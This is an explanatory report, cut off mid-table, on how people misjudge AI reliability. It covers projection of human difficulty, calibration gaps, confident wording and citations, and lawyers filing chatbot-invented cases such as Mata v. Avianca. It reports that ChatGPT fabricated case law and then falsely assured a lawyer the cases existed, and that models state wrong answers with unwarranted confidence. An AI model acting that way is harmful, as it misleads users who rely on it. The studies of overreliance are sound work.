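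People were about as confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as in those of far weaker models, so they were no better at recognizing where it would fail, despite its greater ability. A plausible reason is that a better model gives more right answers, and each of them can raise people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. But the survey never named the model and showed only one answer at a time, so someone who knows she is using GPT-4 and has used it for months might judge it better or worse than these respondents did.

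Individual failures show the problem more clearly than the ranking does. After seeing that a model had correctly tracked soccer players' positions through a series of swaps, survey respondents became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle. Llama-2 (70B) solved the first puzzle and failed the second. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed a question about which of two people had clearly done something wrong: a man who stabbed someone in the heart or a parent who took away a son's games for skipping school.

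These would all have been reasonable inferences about a person. In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues showed people answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without revealing whether each came from a human or an AI system. People's confidence predicted how humans would do on other questions better than it predicted how language models would do. The human answers came from only 15 test-takers and covered two subjects, so this is only tentative evidence of a general pattern.

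### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

*Human projection* means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, base their account of it on how people judge each other. In their model, a person's chance of solving a problem rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the problem's difficulty.

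Suppose a strong student solves an easy problem 99 percent of the time and a weak student solves it 90 percent of the time. On a hard problem, the strong student succeeds 60 percent of the time and the weak student 20 percent. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy problem (10 percent against 1 percent), but only twice as likely to fail the hard one (80 percent against 40 percent). A teacher who sees a new student fail an easy problem therefore has good evidence that the student is weak. Success on the hard problem is strong evidence that the student is strong, since a strong student is three times as likely to solve it. Both students usually solve the easy problem, so success on it is weak evidence of ability.

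Projection comes in when people apply this reasoning to AI and use the wrong difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a user perceives as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (real difficulty for AI)

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the degree of projection. At 0 the user sees correctly what is hard for the system. At 1 the user simply assumes that it struggles where people do.

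To test whether people project, the researchers needed problems whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for the model. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international math test for schoolchildren and measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, answered 82 percent correctly. Its success was essentially unrelated to human difficulty, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level, including those that nearly every adult could solve.

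The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on a selection of these problems, and 222 others to predict the success of a randomly chosen human. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for humans. The drop may be smaller for ChatGPT because people thought it was better at math, and so expected it to fail less on hard problems, rather than because they relied less on human difficulty when judging it. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, predicted human success fell by 3.5 points, about the same as for ChatGPT.

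On average, people predicted that ChatGPT would solve 80 percent of the problems, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, and it solved about 80 percent of both. They trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Someone with these beliefs would check its answers to the hard problems and accept its answers to the easy ones, though both needed checking equally.

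Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. As the teacher example suggests, success raised their confidence more when the problem was hard for people. With a gap of 80 points in difficulty, the extra increase was about 13 percentage points. Failure lowered confidence more when the problem was easy, but this effect was about half as strong. However, participants tried to solve the problems themselves before predicting how ChatGPT would do, which may have made them think more about human difficulty than they would when using a chatbot at work.

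Projection could help explain why a lawyer expects a chatbot's citations to be real. Most people find it harder to explain a complicated legal doctrine than to copy out the name of an existing case, so a chatbot that explains the doctrine well seems able to cite a real case too. But a model without retrieval doesn't look cases up, so it can get the doctrine right and still invent the case.

### Adopting AI for everything or nothing

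Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that experience need not correct these beliefs if users project fully. Suppose that a system outperforms people on hard problems but not on easy ones. A user who gives it only hard problems sees it do better than people, infers that it is more able overall, and so gives it the easy ones too. A user with a low opinion of the system may give it no problems at all, and then he never sees a result that could change his mind. In this model, using the system only for hard problems is not a stable outcome, even when it is the best policy.

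An experiment tested part of this theory. Participants were given 60 math problems, half at grade school level and half at high school level. For each problem, they chose either a random human or an AI system to answer it, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. Humans solved 78 percent of the grade school problems and 23 percent of the high school problems, while the AI solved 66 percent of each kind. Participants then chose who should answer a final 10 problems of each kind.

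Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI all of the final problems, compared with 15 percent in the black box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for the high school problems, and 55 percent of the Morgan group did so, compared with 73 percent of the black box group. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that making AI seem human increases projection.

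The two groups had 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption amounts to about 11 people. In an earlier run with 309 participants, the black box group also over-adopted less but was no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that run hadn't realized which set of problems was harder for humans, so they added the school-level labels. The black box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers controlled for that.

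Based on the success rates in the experiment, the best choice over the final 20 problems yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI and 10.1 from giving everything to humans. Using the AI for too little would therefore have been the worse mistake here. The opposite could easily be true with a system that was worse at easy problems, or with problems where a wrong answer did real damage.

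### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also make people give up on a system that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot for parents on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a store of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it typically gives good advice on something the parent didn't ask about.

Some of these failures seem more sensible than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but the first is an understandable mistake that a human adviser might make, while the second is not. The researchers picked five pairs of real exchanges in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but considered one a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

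They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful exchanges followed by two failures. About half saw the more reasonable failures and the rest saw the stranger ones. Afterward, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw the reasonable failures, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the strange ones. Trust in the chatbot fell 75 percent more among those who saw the strange failures. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the reasonable-failure group used the chatbot (roughly 15 people), compared with 1.3 percent of the strange-failure group (roughly 6).

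Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange failure doesn't mean that Dewey is worse overall. This depends on the fact that Dewey judges similarity between questions differently from a human, so it can confuse two questions that no parent would confuse and still handle most others well. Participants had no way of knowing this, and two baffling answers out of five would put many people off.

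The strange failures were also the safer ones because they were easier to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once and look elsewhere, but would more easily accept an answer that is nearly on topic without thinking. If people lose the most trust over errors they can easily spot, their trust will be a poor guide to the errors that could harm them. For example, a lawyer who misses an invented court case because it has a believable name and a properly formatted citation will not lose any trust in the system.

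Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. A typical user knows very little about how an AI system works, and human performance is at least a familiar starting point for guessing what it can do. A user who ignored human performance and learned about each kind of task separately would make fewer systematic errors but would need much more experience. Which strategy is better depends on how closely a task's difficulty for AI tracks its difficulty for people.

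### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with current models. In the closest follow-up, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in varying order. They fixed its accuracy at 30 percent for finding grammar errors, 60 percent for planning a trip and 90 percent for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose between their own answer and the assistant's, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

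Participants carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A student does something similar when they let a chatbot correct an essay and then trust it to plan a trip. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Real assistants that do well on one task often do well on others, so someone new to an assistant has some reason to carry beliefs over. In this experiment, however, good grammar checking would not have predicted good performance on the other tasks.

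The number of results people saw may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that one answer usually doesn't change what people expect on an unrelated question. Biswas and colleagues gave people ten results from the same assistant before moving them on. Ten may be enough to form a general opinion of a system, when a single answer may not be.

Within a task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified by their own standards. The researchers measured those standards by asking participants in advance how they would react to a right or a wrong answer. For example, a user might start at 50 percent and hold that belief as firmly as if she had already seen four answers, two of them right. After one wrong answer, she should drop to 40 percent (two right out of five), but the typical participant would have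 dropped only to about 45. People can therefore learn too slowly about one task and still generalize too much from it to another.

### Are current models still uneven?

The models in the two original studies are long out of date, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that current models still fail at some things people can do. It calls their abilities "jagged", meaning that they vary widely between tasks and contexts. Projection would do little harm if models were good at everything or failed only where people do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

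Some of the gaps are large. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 problems that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting separate fields in an aerial photo. Three people solved 96.1 percent on average. GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5 percent. Agents that could write and run their own code to analyze the images solved between 24.7 and 50.6 percent. The researchers designed the problems to expose this weakness, and newer models may do better. But a user who had watched one of these models solve a difficult programming problem would probably not have guessed that it would do so badly on these tasks.

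The evidence on ordinary difficulty is more mixed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, with real students on medical, English and college admission exams. Questions that were hard for students were often trivial for the models. Human difficulty poorly predicted which questions the models would miss, perhaps partly because strong models make few errors to predict. On exams like these, assuming that models struggle with the same questions as students would now mostly lead people to trust models too little.

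Other studies find that models and people share some difficulties. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six kinds of cognitive task. Overall, the tasks that were harder for children were also harder for models, and the match was closer for better models. Within a single kind of task, the match was weak. For example, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well people and models understand deliberately confusing computer code. Difficulty for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, correlated with difficulty for people at about 0.24 to 0.30. The other models showed no significant relationship.

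The lack of any relationship between human difficulty and model performance on Dreyfuss and Raux's math problems therefore does not hold generally. Still, how hard people find a task seems to be a weak guide to whether current models can do it. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in performance, so a user who relies heavily on human difficulty will often overestimate or underestimate the model.

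Experience with one model is also a limited guide to another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 software engineering tasks written by experts. The scores of the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. The two models differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. A programmer who has learned where one tends to fail would have to relearn much of this after switching to the other.

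## How do wording, confidence and marketing raise expectations?

Someone who has never tested a chatbot on county zoning law may still judge it by how it words its answers and what she heard about it before using it. Both can lead her to expect more of the chatbot, but neither is good evidence that it can meet those expectations.

### What a confident answer implies

People seldom explain how they know what they say. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works anyway because speakers cooperate. One of his rules, the maxim of quality, is that they say only what they believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. A listener can therefore take a plain assertion as a sign that the speaker has grounds for it. If a colleague tells the lawyer that a case begins on page 412 of a certain volume, she will assume that he looked it up, because hardly anyone would remember such a number.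 Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a similar effect with figures. Listeners treat 50 as approximate and 52 as exact, so a speaker can usually round 52 to 50 but can mislead them by saying 52 when the figure is 50.

Listeners also defend themselves by considering how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim is. A speaker who was sure and wrong loses credibility, which gives people a reason to hedge when they have doubts. Ulmer and colleagues argue that these defenses work less well with chatbots. The lawyer mostly asks about cases she doesn't know, so she can't judge whether an answer is plausible, and she can't see how the model arrived at it. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a test from March 2025 in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, used phrases such as "it appears"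 in only 7.5 percent of its responses, and never declined to answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overconfident wording in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin too.

It is only partly reasonable to draw the same inference from a model's text as from a colleague's remark. Models learn from text by people who mostly followed Grice's maxim, and the page numbers in that text mostly belonged to real cases. But a model without retrieval doesn't look anything up, so a precise page number in its output is not evidence of research.

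According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal activity contains well-calibrated information about how likely it is to answer a question correctly, but the model fails to express this in its text.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and used the probability each model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence. They gave GPT-4o trivia questions, then asked it whether each of its answers was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

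Each model also explained its answers. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations.

The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues compared how far each was from the truth. They sorted judgments into groups by level of confidence and calculated

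calibration error = Σ (group's share of all judgments) × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

If people are 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 60 percent of those are right, the difference for that group is 0.3. The *discrimination gap* is how much worse people are than the model at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC again measures this ability. Here it is the probability that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table lists the calibration error first and the AUC second.

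| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model's own** | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.141 / 0.781 |
| **People's, with default explanations** | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.165 / 0.593 |
| **People's, with wording matched to the model's confidence** | 0.150 / 0.694 | 0.225 / 0.652 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was at least about twice the model's, mainly because they trusted the answers too much. With GPT-4o the calibration gap was small, but people were still only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This second problem is worse for the lawyer, because if she can't reliably tell which citations are wrong, she has to open every one.

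The calibration gap may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o answered 63 percent of the selected questions correctly, compared with 85 percent of the original 5,000. People used to a higher success rate would look overconfident on this selection. The selection affects the discrimination gap less, because the AUC doesn't depend on how high people's confidence is overall.

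### Longer answers and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 participants read explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones and about 9 for the shortest, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging them (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the rest, though the explanations might have helped an expert. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Plausibility as Failure*, where people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-written answers as credible.

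The second experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People were more confident when the explanations sounded surer. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They did this without showing anyone a matched set, by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit. Both gaps narrowed, as the last row of the table shows.

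This improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, the GPT-3.5 figures were 0.203 and 0.649, still better than with default explanations. The prompts could also change the content of an explanation as well as its tone. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about one correct answer, it presented a different answer as correct.

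Better judgment of the model's answers did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and they chose the model's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matched wording didn't change this, since people who knew that an answer was doubtful had no way to find a better one, unlike a lawyer with access to a case database.

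Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than they are. Developers train models on people's ratings, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer.

### Citations as a sign of research

Users of Microsoft's Copilot took citations as a reason not to check, and experiments have found that citations raise trust even when they are worthless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Adding links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

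In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. One citation raised their trust as much as five did. Citations taken at random from other people's questions also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. The system wrote each answer before searching the web for pages that fit it, so even the relevant citations suggested research that had not taken place.

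Citations can also make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. These findings are compatible if links help people who open them and reassure people who don't.

### Does it help when a chatbot expresses doubt?

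Small differences in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" 0 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92 percent for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so there may have been only about 25 judgments per phrase, but reliance clearly rose as the wording became more confident.

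In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI expresses uncertainty. In their experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People may have read the first-person phrase as doubt about that particular answer, and the impersonal one as a sign that medicine has not settled the question.

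Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that a model's expressed doubt can also make people's decisions worse. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a person described pieces and GPT-4.1 placed them. Participants said whether they would accept each move. Most could not see the board and had to judge by the model's message. The table gives the results for four versions of the message.

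| Message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and doubt whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

In the third version, the researchers used the right answers to decide where to add doubt, which no real product could do. The fourth version is the realistic one, and its hedges put people off correct moves more than wrong ones. About 36 percent of the moves were correct, so people would have made the right decision about 56 percent of the time with the description alone and about 54 percent with these hedges added. On these moves, the model's uncertainty identified errors no better than chance. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' confidence was much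 more informative, which is probably why matching the wording to it helped.

It is less obvious why Kim and colleagues found a benefit, since they added expressions of doubt to right and wrong answers alike. (Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report one for the first-person phrases.) Part of the reason may be that the questions were yes-or-no, so participants who rejected a wrong answer were left with the right one. With four options, they would still have had three to choose from. Participants could also open the sources that the search engine linked to.

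Researchers also disagree about visual signals of doubt. Li and Aral found that coloring text by the model's certainty lowered trust. They conclude that this happens whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they never showed people the high-confidence color on its own. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked.

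Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while the other study recorded whether people agreed with it. One can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in an answer. The interface lowered people's stated trust in the model but did not detectably change how much they relied on it.

A friendly tone can raise reliance too. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed more often with a warm-sounding chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. They could check its answers with a fact-checking tool, and 87 percent did so at least once.

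### What people hear before they start

Companies also shape expectations through what they tell people about a product. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own description of its AI search, which claimed that using high-quality web results reduces hallucination. On average, the description had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI and so had the least experience to compare it with. A product's persona matters too. Giving an AI system a human name and logo led more people to hand it every math problem.

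*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a company's pitch by giving some people a false one. Each of 162 Americans used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. First, they saw a page with a model's name, release year, knowledge cutoff, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they would use for a third of the participants, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest. They then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases from sets of initials.

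People who had seen the overstated page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before using it, compared with 5.33 for the accurate page and 4.79 for the understated one. Using the model narrowed these differences but did not eliminate them.

The page also affected how people worked, mainly on the task with initials. People who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's wording, while those who expected a weaker one wrote longer messages and collaborated more. This task was both the last and the most open-ended, so the experiment can't show whether its position or its open-endedness explains why the effect appeared mainly there.

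The quality of the finished work rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the model's actual tier. The page's estimated effect was 0.14, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a small effect remains possible.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted changes in people's impressions of a model. When the model's score for meeting expectations was one standard deviation higher, ratings of its usefulness and ease of use improved by 0.47 standard deviations and ratings of its intelligence by 0.50. When its task performance was one standard deviation higher, those ratings changed by −0.01 and 0.11, and neither change was statistically significant.

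The contrast is probably less sharp than it appears from these numbers. The same person judged, in the same session, whether a model met expectations and whether it seemed intelligent, so the two ratings would tend to agree. Performance was also hard to measure. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, though the raters agreed with each other no better. This noise would hide part of any real link between performance and impressions. Users can also hardly be expected to base their opinion of a model on how funny its phrases are, since even trained judges disagree about that.

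Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about user ratings. A high rating may come from a strong model that did what people expected or from a weaker one that surprised them. If a law firm's staff rate a new research tool above the old one, part of the difference may come from how the firm introduced it. The firm could hide the tools' names during a trial, ask staff beforehand what they expect and take that into account, or have someone grade the finished work without knowing which tool produced it. Morabito and colleagues also apply this warning to public leaderboards based on users' preferences. But the best known of these, Chatbot Arena, hides the models' names until people have voted, and the experiment did not test blind comparisons. The warning applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know which model they are supposed to be using.

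## Why do lawyers keep filing citations to cases that do not exist?

A lawyer who cites an invented case usually has to explain to a judge what he believed and what he checked. Chat logs seldom contain this information, so court records are some of the best evidence on why people trust AI systems too much. But even when a lawyer answers questions under oath, it can be hard to tell whether he misunderstood the system or failed to check its output.

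### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz had always practiced in state courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, two large legal databases, and the service it used gave him limited access to federal cases.

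Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from news reports and relatives but never used. He assumed it was "like a super search engine". When he asked it to argue his point about bankruptcy, it produced general arguments without citing a case. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz did find two of ChatGPT's cases in his own database, which may have made the others seem real.

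Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. The firm filed it on March 1.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up", he later testified. At some point he looked for *Varghese* and could not find it. Castel could not establish whether this was before the brief was filed, but it was before his and LoDuca's next submission.

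On April 11 and 12, Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions. Schwartz took this to mean that the court had also searched for them and not found them. On April 25, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, attributed them to an unnamed "online database", and said that they could not find one of the cases. The text of *Varghese* begins with one man's death and then becomes another man's complaint that an airline denied him boarding. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish".

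Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that the case existed and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May, he presented this exchange as a sign that the chatbot had misled him. In June, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the change of story against him.

The lawyers first admitted on May 25 that ChatGPT had made up the cases. In June, Castel found that both had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay a total of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

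### When did the belief stop being an excuse?

Schwartz mistakenly thought he was using a search engine, so he assumed the cases existed. That belief could also explain why his failed search did not alarm him at first. He had limited access to federal cases, so he would expect some real ones to be missing.

This explanation became weaker with each failed search. Suppose he started out 99 percent sure that *Varghese* was real, and that a search for a real case fails one time in 20, while a search for an invented case always fails. Each failure then multiplies the odds of an invention by 20:

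| | Chance that the case was invented |
|---|---|
| **Before any search** | 1% |
| **After Schwartz could not find it** | 17% |
| **After Avianca's lawyers could not find it** | 80% |
| **After the court could not find it** | 99% |

The real chance would rise more slowly, because all three searches could miss an obscure case for the same reason. But ChatGPT had cited *Varghese* to the Federal Reporter, a standard series of published decisions, so obscurity was a poor explanation for the failed searches. Schwartz also knew of free websites where he could enter such a citation and read the decision.

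Only someone who saw no chance of an invention would have been unmoved, since 20 times zero is zero. Schwartz claimed he saw no such chance until May, but Castel did not believe him. Castel applied a legal test called conscious avoidance, which covers a person who knows that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, but not a person who really believed the opposite.

The finding against Schwartz therefore rests on the excerpts he prepared in April and his misleading statements afterward, not on his first use of ChatGPT. Castel writes that "poor and sloppy research" would only have been unreasonable, and that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. Schwartz's mistaken belief about ChatGPT explains the brief, but by late April he was ignoring evidence that the belief was wrong.

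LoDuca apparently did not know how Schwartz had found the cases, so a better understanding of chatbots would not have helped him. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith because he signed the brief without making any inquiry, although he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with this area of law.

### How many cases are there?

Willison, a programmer, blogged about the case in 2023 and later recalled hoping that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake (Willison, 2025). By May 2025, there were 116 known cases in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

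The count came from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. On October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total was 2,334 by late November.

Each entry in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is a decision by a court or tribunal, not a filing or an invented case. Charlotin says he includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI, plus a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. *Mata*, with ten fabricated authorities by his count, is one entry, and so is a decision about a single false quotation. The database omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a judge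 noticed but did not discuss.

Most of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and the median dollar amount, where there was one, was $3,000. For January 2026, Charlotin often lists a warning as the only outcome. The people who apparently relied on AI that month include a prosecutor in California and a judge in India.

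The growth has stopped, at least for now. In the spring of 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number had plateaued at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). Newer figures in Robert's article show a decline from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

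Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The totals for the first two quarters are now higher than the plateau he described in the spring, which suggests that he finds many decisions months after courts issue them. Decisions also come some time after the filings they concern, so a decline in the fall of 2026 partly reflects what people filed in the spring and summer.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites surveys in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work. Among law firms' summer associates, the share was 96 percent, up from 80 percent a year earlier. With use growing that fast, the number of cases could rise even if each user became more careful. Charlotin himself told Robert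 that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

Researchers have better data for science, where they can check references without waiting for a complaint. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025. A similar audit of court filings would show how much the database misses.

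### Who gets caught?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the law firms behind 114 American cases that Charlotin had recorded by October 2025, leaving out people who represented themselves. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant's in 31 percent. The AI tool is known in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

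Pfefferkorn suggests that these lawyers have heavy workloads and little support, so a tool that is supposed to save time is attractive to them. This is plausible, but the 90 percent figure doesn't by itself show that small firms make the mistake more often. She describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any sample. Showing a higher risk would require comparing their share of these cases with their share of all court filings. The audit that Yin describes found that invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams of authors, which is consistent with a higher risk for small firms.

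Lawyers at large firms make these mistakes too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent corporate firm, apologized to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing full of AI errors. In 2025, a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, a national injury firm, over motions that cited eight nonexistent cases. The citations came from the firm's own AI platform, so the lawyers involved did not lack resources.

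### What do the lawyers say?

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer offered a formal explanation or apology. The explanations include vertigo, malware, a spouse's death and an internet failure shortly before a midnight deadline. Most can be sorted by what the lawyer believed.

| Explanation | Example | Was there a wrong belief about AI? |
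|---|---|---|
| **Did not know that models invent cases** | A California lawyer, fined $10,000, said he had not been aware that generative AI often fabricates legal sources. | Yes, about AI in general |
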